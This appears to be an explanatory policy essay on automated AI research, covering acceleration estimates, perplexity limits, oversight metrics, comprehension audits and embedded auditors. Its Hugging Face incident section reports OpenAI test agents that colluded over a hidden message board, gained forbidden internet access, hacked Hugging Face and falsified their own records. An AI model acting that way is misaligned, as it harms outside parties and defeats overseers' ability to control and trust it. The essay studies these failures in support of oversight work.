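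The speed of an explosion depends on λ and β separately, as well as on their ratio. Growth models usually assume that λ is at most 1 because extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work, as Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. An average of 1.40 implies the opposite, that doubling the researchers more than doubles the speed. If λ is 1 and β is lowered to keep *r* at 1.39, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. (Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for 1 + λ − β. With these estimates both formulas happen to give 1.39, because β is so close to 1.)

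Ord's main concern is the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. Growth can keep accelerating toward a vertical line on the graph only if this time shrinks toward zero. The last doubling in the worked example takes about two weeks, but a frontier training run can take three months or more, so labs would have to find most of the later improvements without training a new model from scratch. Reports on how long training runs and experiments take would help show whether they could.

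### Uncertainty in the estimates of *r*

The central estimates of *r* for the three subfields are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals are wide. These intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right, run from 0.73 to 2.09 in the first subfield, 0.38 to 2.71 in the second and 1.07 to 3.21 in the third. Two of the three extend below 1, so the data suggest acceleration but don't rule out the right-hand column of the table.

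These intervals do not capture every source of error. The estimates are probably too high, because labs' compute grew rapidly during the years in question and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger experiments. In a software-driven explosion, the supply of chips would stay roughly constant, so *r* would be lower than the historical data suggest.

Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, including better tools for AI agents. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary researchers, although many mediocre scientists may never match one genius.

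The measure of labor could bias the result in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted the distinct authors who had published in each subfield, which leaves out people in neighboring fields whose ideas contributed. Existing estimates also track the cost of training a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on the cost of running one. Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

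Labs could reduce several of these uncertainties with data they already have, and spending is the best example. Suppose software quality doubles twice whenever a lab doubles both its research labor and its experimental compute, so the combined return is 2. An explosion driven by software alone would add labor without adding chips, so only labor's part of this return, *r*, counts. Economists commonly estimate an input's part from its share of spending, assuming that companies divide their budgets to get the most out of each dollar. If labor accounts for 60% of the spending, *r* is 1.2 and progress accelerates, but at 40%, *r* is 0.8 and progress fades.

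Labor here includes the compute that runs AI researchers. If a lab reported only its salaries and total compute, the government could not tell these two cases apart.

### Perplexity and the problem of gaming

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about whether one number could measure AI progress well enough to be used to limit it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or word fragment. Its loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

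OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematics problems once it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Those values correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements," in a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Labs would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specified milestone.

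One advantage of perplexity as an indicator of the pace of progress is that it works regardless of how much of the research is automated, as Pachocki notes. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most obvious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists these examples, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index:

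| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores well below o3, a reasoning model. Loss, which measures error in predicting text, also failed to reflect progress over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning. A regulator who watched only loss would have seen a plateau while Epoch AI's index was accelerating. The loss has since begun to fall quickly again.

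In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how much this matters across 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. If the leading labs' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a cap left later training as the only way to improve.

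Labs would then have a strong reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path." Once a limit depends on an indicator, companies have a reason to pursue the kinds of progress that the indicator leaves out.

Labs could also change the number itself. According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan replied that choices about training and the format of the test can shift the loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to something that occurs in the text, but it could be as capable as any other model. A real lab would need a subtler method. Under a cap, it would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is, which is probably easier than making a weak model look good.

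Even honest scores are hard to compare between labs. Each lab tests on its own code, so Kaplan would compare only the slopes of the curves. Labs also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one lab splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150. Their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.67. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any common limit.

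An independent body could solve this part of the problem fairly simply by keeping a secret collection of recent text, testing every lab's models on it, and scoring the results per character. Ivanov already adjusts for differences in tokens, and found that testing on code or on web pages made little difference to the main result. However, the measure would still leave out reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to combine several indicators, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

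The last of these again involves the labs' own estimates of automation, which are easier to game than perplexity. For instance, a company could have staff approve an agent's work at more points so that the work no longer counted as having only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues expect that some companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate it to investors. If the government and investors received the same figure, these incentives might partly offset each other, but that would not make the figure accurate.

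### Recognizing the onset

The worked example helps explain why Chan and colleagues did not precisely define the onset of an intelligence explosion. Progress in the example never jumps suddenly. When the first doubling ends, four and a half months after full automation, progress is only 1.3 times as fast as at the start.

Existing measurements are much less precise than that. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic looked for a change of pace in its capability index around the release of Claude Mythos Preview. The index's growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) if the faster trend begins with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.28 times) if it begins with the next model, Opus 4.6. The two estimates differ almost entirely because of the choice of starting point.

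The index is only a rough measure of software quality, since more compute also raises it, and neither figure proves that automation caused the change. If a government had no better data and compared the figures with the September paper's example, an acceleration of 1.86 times would place the lab about nine months into the process, with about eight months left before progress became ten times as fast. An acceleration of 4.28 times would leave less than three months.

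## What labs would report about human oversight

The third group of information that Chan and colleagues request covers decisions to widen internal use of AI, AI's part in high-stakes research decisions, human oversight, and incidents. It addresses the danger that a lab could lose track of what its AI systems are doing even while it accurately reports the speed of its research. As people do less of the research, they may lose the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems. Chan and colleagues add that recent systems have become harder to oversee, and that no one has yet solved how to use AI to oversee AI reliably.

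The March paper proposes ways to count some of these things, after defining what the counts should track.

### The oversight gap

In the March paper, Chan and colleagues treat oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking an agent's code for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the research needs (oversight demand) and the oversight it gets (oversight achieved). Oversight capacity is the oversight a lab could achieve if it fully used its experts, staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved can fall well short of capacity because checking takes a lot of resources or because people neglect it.

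Suppose hours of careful review were a good measure of oversight. A lab's research needs 1,000 hours of review a week. Its staff and tools could supply 1,200 but supply only 800, so the gap is 200 hours. The lab then automates more of its work and doubles its output, which now needs 2,000 hours of review. New monitoring tools raise capacity to 2,500 hours, but managers are in a hurry and the lab does only 1,200. It does 50% more review than before and has capacity to spare, but the gap has grown from 200 hours to 800.

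No such unit exists in practice, and companies and governments would disagree about how much oversight is worth its cost. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on whether demand for oversight is rising or falling rather than on its absolute level.

Automation can narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs of their actions and reasoning, which can make their work easier to check than a person's. A company can monitor them continuously, which few employees would accept. AI tools can do part of the checking, perhaps better or more cheaply than people, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes to begin with.

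But automation can also widen it. Agents work faster than people, so there is more to check, and their results may be hard to understand. Each decision also matters more if it could lead to a big jump in capabilities. A company that employs fewer researchers has fewer people to notice an error, and those who stay may lose their detailed knowledge of the code because they no longer write it. In the extreme case, a handful of people would decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities.

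The gap narrows if researchers use the time automation saves them to do more checking, but using that time to make AI more capable increases the demand for oversight.

### Five indicators

Five metrics from the March paper are most relevant to the gap. Chan and colleagues rate each one for feasibility and sensitivity, which is roughly how much a company could lose if the information got out.

| Indicator | What the lab would record | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
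|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped decisions such as launching a training run or dividing compute among teams | Low to moderate | High |
| Researcher time | How staff divide their time, including the share they spend reviewing AI output | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work | The share of outputs with defects, how serious they are and how long they took to find | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
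| Subversion incidents | The number and severity of attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehavior | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take, and what human approval each one needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Staff could fill in the survey on high-stakes decisions whenever they approve something like a training run. They would report whether AI proposed the options, analyzed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes, and how people oversaw the AI. The questions are simple enough, but a company would first have to define which decisions are high-stakes, and staff may play down the AI's role to protect their reputations.

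Time-tracking software measures oversight achieved more directly, because it shows how long people spend reviewing AI output, but it doesn't show how hard they concentrate.

To measure defects, a lab would take random samples of code changes, data analyses and training logs. For each one, it would record whether a person had reviewed it and when any defect was found. Of the five measures, only this one directly counts the mistakes that reviewers missed. It also takes the most effort. People can usually agree on what counts as a bug in code, but they may disagree for years about a flaw in a scientific analysis. Existing checks may also be better at catching human errors than AI errors.

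Subversion is even harder to define. An agent that manipulates a test result may be pursuing its own goal or may have misunderstood its instructions. The count of subversion incidents could also be far too low if AI systems avoid detection.

Permission lists are the easiest of the five to compile, because any lab that uses research agents already has to decide what they may access. But practice may differ from the written rules, since managers can grant exceptions freely and the required human approval may be a formality.

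None of the five tracks oversight capacity. To measure it, Chan and colleagues propose experiments in which a lab instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a copy of the lab's working environment, then counts how often its monitors detect the sabotage.

### Two figures that look harmless apart

To show why the indicators belong together, Chan and colleagues give the example of a lab where AI plays a growing part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work become more common.

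Suppose a lab makes 40 high-stakes research decisions a quarter. In the spring, staff adopt an AI recommendation without significant changes in four of them, and by the autumn in 24. This isn't necessarily alarming, because the AI may have become a better adviser. Over the same period, the share of AI-generated analyses with a serious defect that reviewers miss rises from 1% to 3%. That also looks tolerable, because most of the analyses concern small experiments and 97% still have no such defect.

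Suppose that each recommendation rests on one analysis and that defects are equally common in all the analyses. In the spring, the lab would expect 4 × 1% = 0.04 high-stakes decisions a quarter to be based on a serious undetected mistake, or about one every six years. By the autumn, it would expect 24 × 3% = 0.72 a quarter, or almost three a year. The growth in the AI's role alone would have raised the rate to about one a year, and the increase in defects alone would have raised it to about one every two years.

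A government might receive the results of the decision survey but not the defect rate. The March paper lists the survey, but not the defect rate, among its promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments. The September paper's request for incident reports probably wouldn't cover a faulty analysis that nobody noticed at the time. A regulator could still obtain the defect rate by broadly interpreting the request about how companies oversee their systems.

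### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two people from METR, an AI evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure its models' hacking ability. Each agent was meant to work alone, and some of their tasks were impossible. Agents found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat on the test. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to try to learn how the test was scored. Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions.

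There had been signs of trouble for two months. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it give this sequence:

- **May 12.** During a training run, an agent left the first note asking other agents for help.
- **Around May 26.** Agents gained forbidden access to the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed this and the messages.
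- **June 27.** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test, who were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **July 5.** The agents had overloaded the service, and another alert led staff to take it offline and fix some of its weaknesses. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Hacking tests resumed two days later.
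- **July 11 to 13.** Agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on July 16.
- **July 19 and 20.** A further alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it found evidence that its own agents were involved.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. They covered many of its main training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI had also left off safeguards it uses for customers, to measure the models' full abilities.

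Of the reports that Chan and colleagues propose, incident reports had the best chance of revealing the problem beforehand. OpenAI staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet about six weeks before the break-in, and responders saw the message board again two weeks before it. But a legal deadline for reporting incidents would not have helped unless someone recognized these events as reportable. The responders in June understood roughly what the agents were doing and still let the test continue. A quarterly summary would probably have come too late, since the second quarter ended only 11 days before the attack.

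A description of how OpenAI oversaw its systems could have exposed the gap in its monitoring, though not what the agents did. A regulator who read it might have asked why the monitors covered agents that wrote code but not agents instructed to hack. The problem may extend beyond OpenAI. In September, Chan told reporters that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

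OpenAI found other evidence only afterwards, when it reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model in the attack. Unauthorized communication had stayed about equally common throughout the run, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, had increased sharply. A simple count would have missed that increase, so incident figures need to include severity. Checking a sample of test results might have caught the cheating, but only after it had happened.

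The remaining indicators would have revealed nothing useful. Nobody had asked these agents for advice, so a survey on high-stakes decisions would not have included them. Time records might have shown that staff spent few hours reading the agents' transcripts, but not what the transcripts contained. A permission list would have been misleading, because it would have shown that agents in these tests could neither use the internet nor communicate with one another when they were doing both.

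OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate with hindsight, after improving its monitors' ability to recognize this behavior. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also writing clearer rules on which behavior staff must escalate and who can stop a run. A lab could fairly easily report such rules to a government, along with the number of severe alerts it received and its response times.

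According to The Decoder, METR wants all AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally through independent researchers.

### More than people can read

The outside investigators had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. METR acknowledges that they had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents." Gioino reports that Chan called the tools "super, super unreliable" at the September briefing.

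The agents' attempts to falsify their records made the job harder. Greenblatt (2026) notes in the summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false results that agents had deliberately produced. All of these were small tests that were easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people and were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer. But a better forgery could mislead a human reader whatever its purpose.

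People can notice something this widespread without reading every transcript. Suppose OpenAI launched 50,000 agents and 1,200 of them, or 2.4%, used the message board. Someone who read 100 transcripts at random would have had a 91% chance of finding at least one that did. The reader would still have needed the time to get through a very long transcript and the expertise to see what was wrong with it.

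Ordinary research poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes several people at the labs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

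These are anecdotes, so Bodkin and colleagues also measured how closely people review code in public AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with visible signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. A fall to about 36% would result if reviewers wrote as many comments as before on almost three times as much code.

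The share of changes that received any human review was steadier, at around 80% where there was no sign of AI. It fell below 30% for a few accounts that submit changes in bulk. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved. Frontier labs may differ from public projects, and many contributors probably use AI without leaving a trace. Still, the results show why a lab should report more than whether a person reviewed each change, since that figure can stay at 80% while the reviews become much less thorough.

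Bodkin and colleagues find a similar weakness in Anthropic's figure of 26%. It covers work in which a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs," which does not require understanding those outputs. They also cite a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI impaired developers' understanding of a new programming library and their ability to read and debug code. If the same happens at the labs, the people who approve AI's work will gradually become less able to judge it.

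### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues mainly criticize metrics like those in the March paper for lacking a threshold for action. A government might learn that AI influences 60% of a lab's major decisions, but nobody has established whether that is too much. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish figures, but neither company has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits on its research. Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics measure automation only after it has happened.

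In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. An audit would work as follows:

1. The auditor picks a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to the way a lab trains its models. Some choices are random, and others follow signs that people have not looked closely at the work.
2. The auditor studies the code, results and records without telling the staff responsible.
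3. Those staff then attend a meeting at short notice, similar to a thesis defense and lasting perhaps 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.
4. The auditor grades the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect.
5. After a failure, the lab pauses the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including release for internal use, until it has fixed the problem. Repeated failures can cost the whole unit its permission to release anything. Staff can appeal to a review board.

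To meet the standard, staff would need a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behavior and the research process, and a good familiarity with the results. Because no one knows much about the inner workings of AI models, staff would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field understands.

Auditors need to examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of a lab's contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When a quarter of the contributions would fail, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance. If only 5% would fail, the same 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. A small number of random audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but could easily miss a single team that no longer understands what its agents are doing.

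Unlike the metrics, this gives a lab a clear point at which to stop. But the threshold applies to how well researchers understand a project, not how dangerous it is, so they could give an excellent account of a project they should never have started. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI staff could probably have explained the design of the test environment very well without knowing about the software flaws that let the agents out. An auditor who asked how the agents had reached their answers might have exposed the cheating, but only if that test was in the sample.

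Staff might also cram for the meeting or rehearse their answers. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and unexpected follow-up questions. They also rule out punishing individuals, which gives people less reason to cheat. Some AI researchers would reject the premise and let AI systems check one another's work. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this to be safe, so it cannot yet replace human understanding.

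No lab has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which a failure would not restrict the lab's work. The auditors would still need months of access to the lab's code, records and staff, as well as an expert researcher's technical knowledge, which few people have.

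## What an embedded auditor is

An outsider with long access to a lab could, for example, perform a comprehension audit, but Chan and colleagues don't define the job. They say only that embedded third parties could "audit or supervise" research. For auditing, they cite *Frontier AI Auditing*, a long January 2026 proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues that shares three authors with the September paper. For supervision, they cite Peter Wills's 2025 article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, which Wills summarizes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*.

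An auditor examines a company and states a conclusion, while a supervisor is a public servant who can also make the company change what it does.

### Testing, auditing, monitoring and supervising

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes AI systems or the organizations that run them. "Verification" means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as how much compute a training run used. The audits they propose do both and depend on information that the company has not published. In practice, outside scrutiny of a lab could take four forms:

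| Activity | Who acts | When | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | A private evaluator or government institute | Usually shortly before release | The model, often only through the interface customers use | Can report a danger, but the lab decides what to do |
| Periodic audit | An independent auditor | Once or twice a year, or after a major event | Internal records, staff interviews and a range of systems | Can refuse to endorse the lab's claims |
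| Continuous monitoring | Software, plus someone who answers its alerts | All the time | Live data on settings, compute use or agents' actions | Can raise an alarm or suspend a certificate |
| Resident supervision | Public officials | Throughout the year | Whatever documents, meetings and staff the officials ask for | Can demand changes, delay a deployment or revoke a license |

These activities overlap, since a supervisor would also read test results and receive alerts. Model testing is the most common today and the least suited to research automation. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a lab is using a model internally, long before it has built the version that outsiders usually test. Many of these risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover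 every deployment. Apollo, which tests models for signs of scheming against their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator. But the Hugging Face incident, which began in an unmonitored internal test, supports Apollo's argument.

### Auditing a whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole. They warn of "abstraction errors," in which an auditor is right about the part they examined and wrong about the company. There are four main ways to make one:

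- The auditor examines the best-known system and misses a riskier one. Labs have many models at any time, including internal research tools with broader permissions than the public product.
- The lab changes something after the audit. The model may be identical, but a new tool or a looser filter can make it much more dangerous.
- Each part is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that takes many steps over a long period.
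- The lab guards its public service well and its research systems badly. Someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without any of the safeguards customers encounter.

To avoid these errors, an auditor has to examine the lab's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. A lab that cannot account for its compute may be running a system the auditor doesn't know about. Decision records and interviews help the auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence. If staff describe a habit of cutting corners, for example, the lab's safety documents deserve less weight.

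Labs have good reason to worry about giving auditors this access. Copies that an auditor takes off-site could be stolen, and an auditor who works for several labs might carry ideas between them. Brundage and colleagues borrow solutions from other industries. Auditors could work on the company's premises, use devices that the company monitors, or let only part of the team see the most sensitive material. But the company should not be able to watch the auditor's tests, because it could then train its models to pass them. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about whatever it is withholding.

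### The four AI Assurance Levels

Even with good access, a three-week audit cannot justify as much confidence as a three-year one. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion. The cost estimates in the table are very rough, and the last column gives the authors' expectations in January 2026.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor could miss | Cost | Feasible |
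|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, the company's written statements, a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals of key systems, samples of logs, compute records, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
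| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions, with live monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

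The dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, partly because nobody could yet track a lab's use of compute reliably enough to rule out a hidden project. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the auditor must assume that a powerful organization is trying to cheat, such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

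An auditor is working at AAL-3 if they stay in a lab for years, see major decisions as they happen and may look into anything. On its most ambitious reading, the September proposal therefore requires a kind of auditing that was not yet feasible, according to the paper it cites. Governments could start with AAL-2, but at that level the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they sampled are typical. A lab that wanted to hide how far it had automated its research could probably keep its best research system out of the sample.

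### The case for discretion

Wills starts from a different problem: nobody knows enough about frontier AI to write good detailed rules for it. Supervision, as it developed in banking, lets officials gather information well beyond a routine compliance check by reading internal documents, attending meetings and questioning staff at all levels. They can then use their own judgment about what to do.

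For AI, a legislature would first prohibit companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute, unless they submit to supervision. Supervised companies would file regular reports, and supervisors would ask for more when something worried them. At first, supervisors might only give informal advice and pass good safety practices from one lab to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a company's license.

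Suppose a fixed legal rule requires a person to approve every training run an agent proposes. A lab could comply by having someone click a button 50 times a day, and an inspector who only enforced the rule would find nothing wrong. A supervisor could ask how long the approver spends on each proposal and, if the answer was ten seconds, tell the lab to change its procedure. The supervisor could also exempt small experiments from approval. Wills argues that this flexibility lets governments build expertise without restricting research too early, and that companies have a reason to be candid if candor earns them lighter treatment.

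The drawbacks come from the same flexibility. Officials may be arbitrary, or so cautious that they obstruct useful work, and companies may not know how to comply. Officials may also become too deferential to an industry that understands the technology better and pays far higher salaries. Their files would attract hackers, and politicians might keep adding to their duties until they neglected the worst risks. Wills thinks careful design and hiring can keep these problems manageable.

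*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that supervision is justified only if no other kind of regulation would achieve the goal, the goal is important enough to outweigh the risks of discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the most doubtful, because governments have so little experience with the milder alternative, in which labs must report and independent auditors check the reports. The example of the 50 clicks suggests how that alternative could fail. A good auditor would notice the clicks too, but would not have the authority to make the lab stop.

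### Who employs the auditor

An embedded auditor could be private or governmental, and the private ones differ a good deal depending on who pays them.

An auditor paid by the lab can offer high salaries, hire specialists quickly and compare practices across several clients, but relying on the lab for income can compromise its independence. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting frauds at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. A Council on Foreign Relations article compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

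Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If an auditor's only clients were frontier labs that paid equal fees, it would need at least seven to stay below 15% and at least eleven to stay below 10%. There may not be that many frontier labs, in which case the auditor would need other business or the limit would have to be higher.

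Payment from another source helps, and Brundage and colleagues require it from AAL-3 upward, but that money may still come from the industry. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, has carried out no paid evaluations and received nothing directly from AI developers in 2025. Yet according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue that year came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donations were unconditional, and Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures. But an evaluator that gets more than a third of its income from people whose wealth may depend on the labs is not fully independent of them. A compulsory levy on all the labs, distributed by an outside body, would make evaluators more independent.

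Neither kind of private auditor has any legal power of its own. A contract determines what they may see and whom they may tell, unless a law does. The contract may stop them from telling the government, which would defeat the purpose of the September proposal. Private auditors can also be sued, or lose their access after an unwelcome finding.

Government staff don't depend on the lab for business, and a law can give them the right to demand documents and punish a refusal. They can also handle classified information, which private auditors often can't see. But they may be just as secretive toward the public, and they answer to politicians who may want to help or hurt a particular company.

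Their greatest difficulty is expertise. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists or adapt quickly enough. Third Way, a think tank, puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, at $15 million, which it considers too little even to test models reliably. If an AAL-3 audit costs $4 million a year, auditing four labs would take more than CAISI's whole budget. A government could easily afford that, so the lack of money is a political choice. Finding enough specialists is harder. Wills hopes that some experts will accept lower pay for the chance to make important decisions.

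Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, with a body that can accredit auditors and revoke their accreditation. Using private auditors would also avoid giving the government all power over AI. Several of the authors work for organizations that could do this auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their arrangement could still serve the September proposal if a law required labs to admit the auditors and required the auditors to report to the government.

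### Hard cases

Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance and another of Brundage's co-authors, has objected that the term "embedded evaluators" is ambiguous. In September he was one of more than 100 people who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter meant to make the term more specific. The signatories want embedded evaluators to have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, editorial control over their reports, and protection from retaliation. The evaluators would assess the company's practices as well as its models, so they would be auditors in the terms used here.

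Two months later, Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Its staff will work on site from early December and review OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. They can see raw reasoning from a handful of models, many transcripts and some safety documentation. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors in all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but finds that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September, although both the pledge and the pilot are called "embedded."

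An embedded auditor needs access to records as well as a place inside the lab. Suppose a lab gives a reviewer a desk, a badge and a weekly meeting with managers, but no right to read logs. This person is embedded in the literal sense, but can check only what managers choose to mention. They could confirm that a safety meeting took place, but not that an agent stayed within its permissions. A reviewer across town who could read every log would be a much better auditor. Being on site still helps, because people say things in person that they wouldn't put in an email, and a lab may refuse to let its most sensitive material leave the building.

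Whether a reviewer who sees everything but may publish nothing is an auditor depends on who else hears the conclusion. If only the managers do, the reviewer is in effect a consultant. If a regulator does, the reviewer serves the September paper's purpose of getting the information to governments. The Transluce pilot falls in between. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that exist only inside the company. The public will therefore learn least about the models that matter most for research automation. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories would allow only temporary redactions, for specific reasons such as security and privacy.

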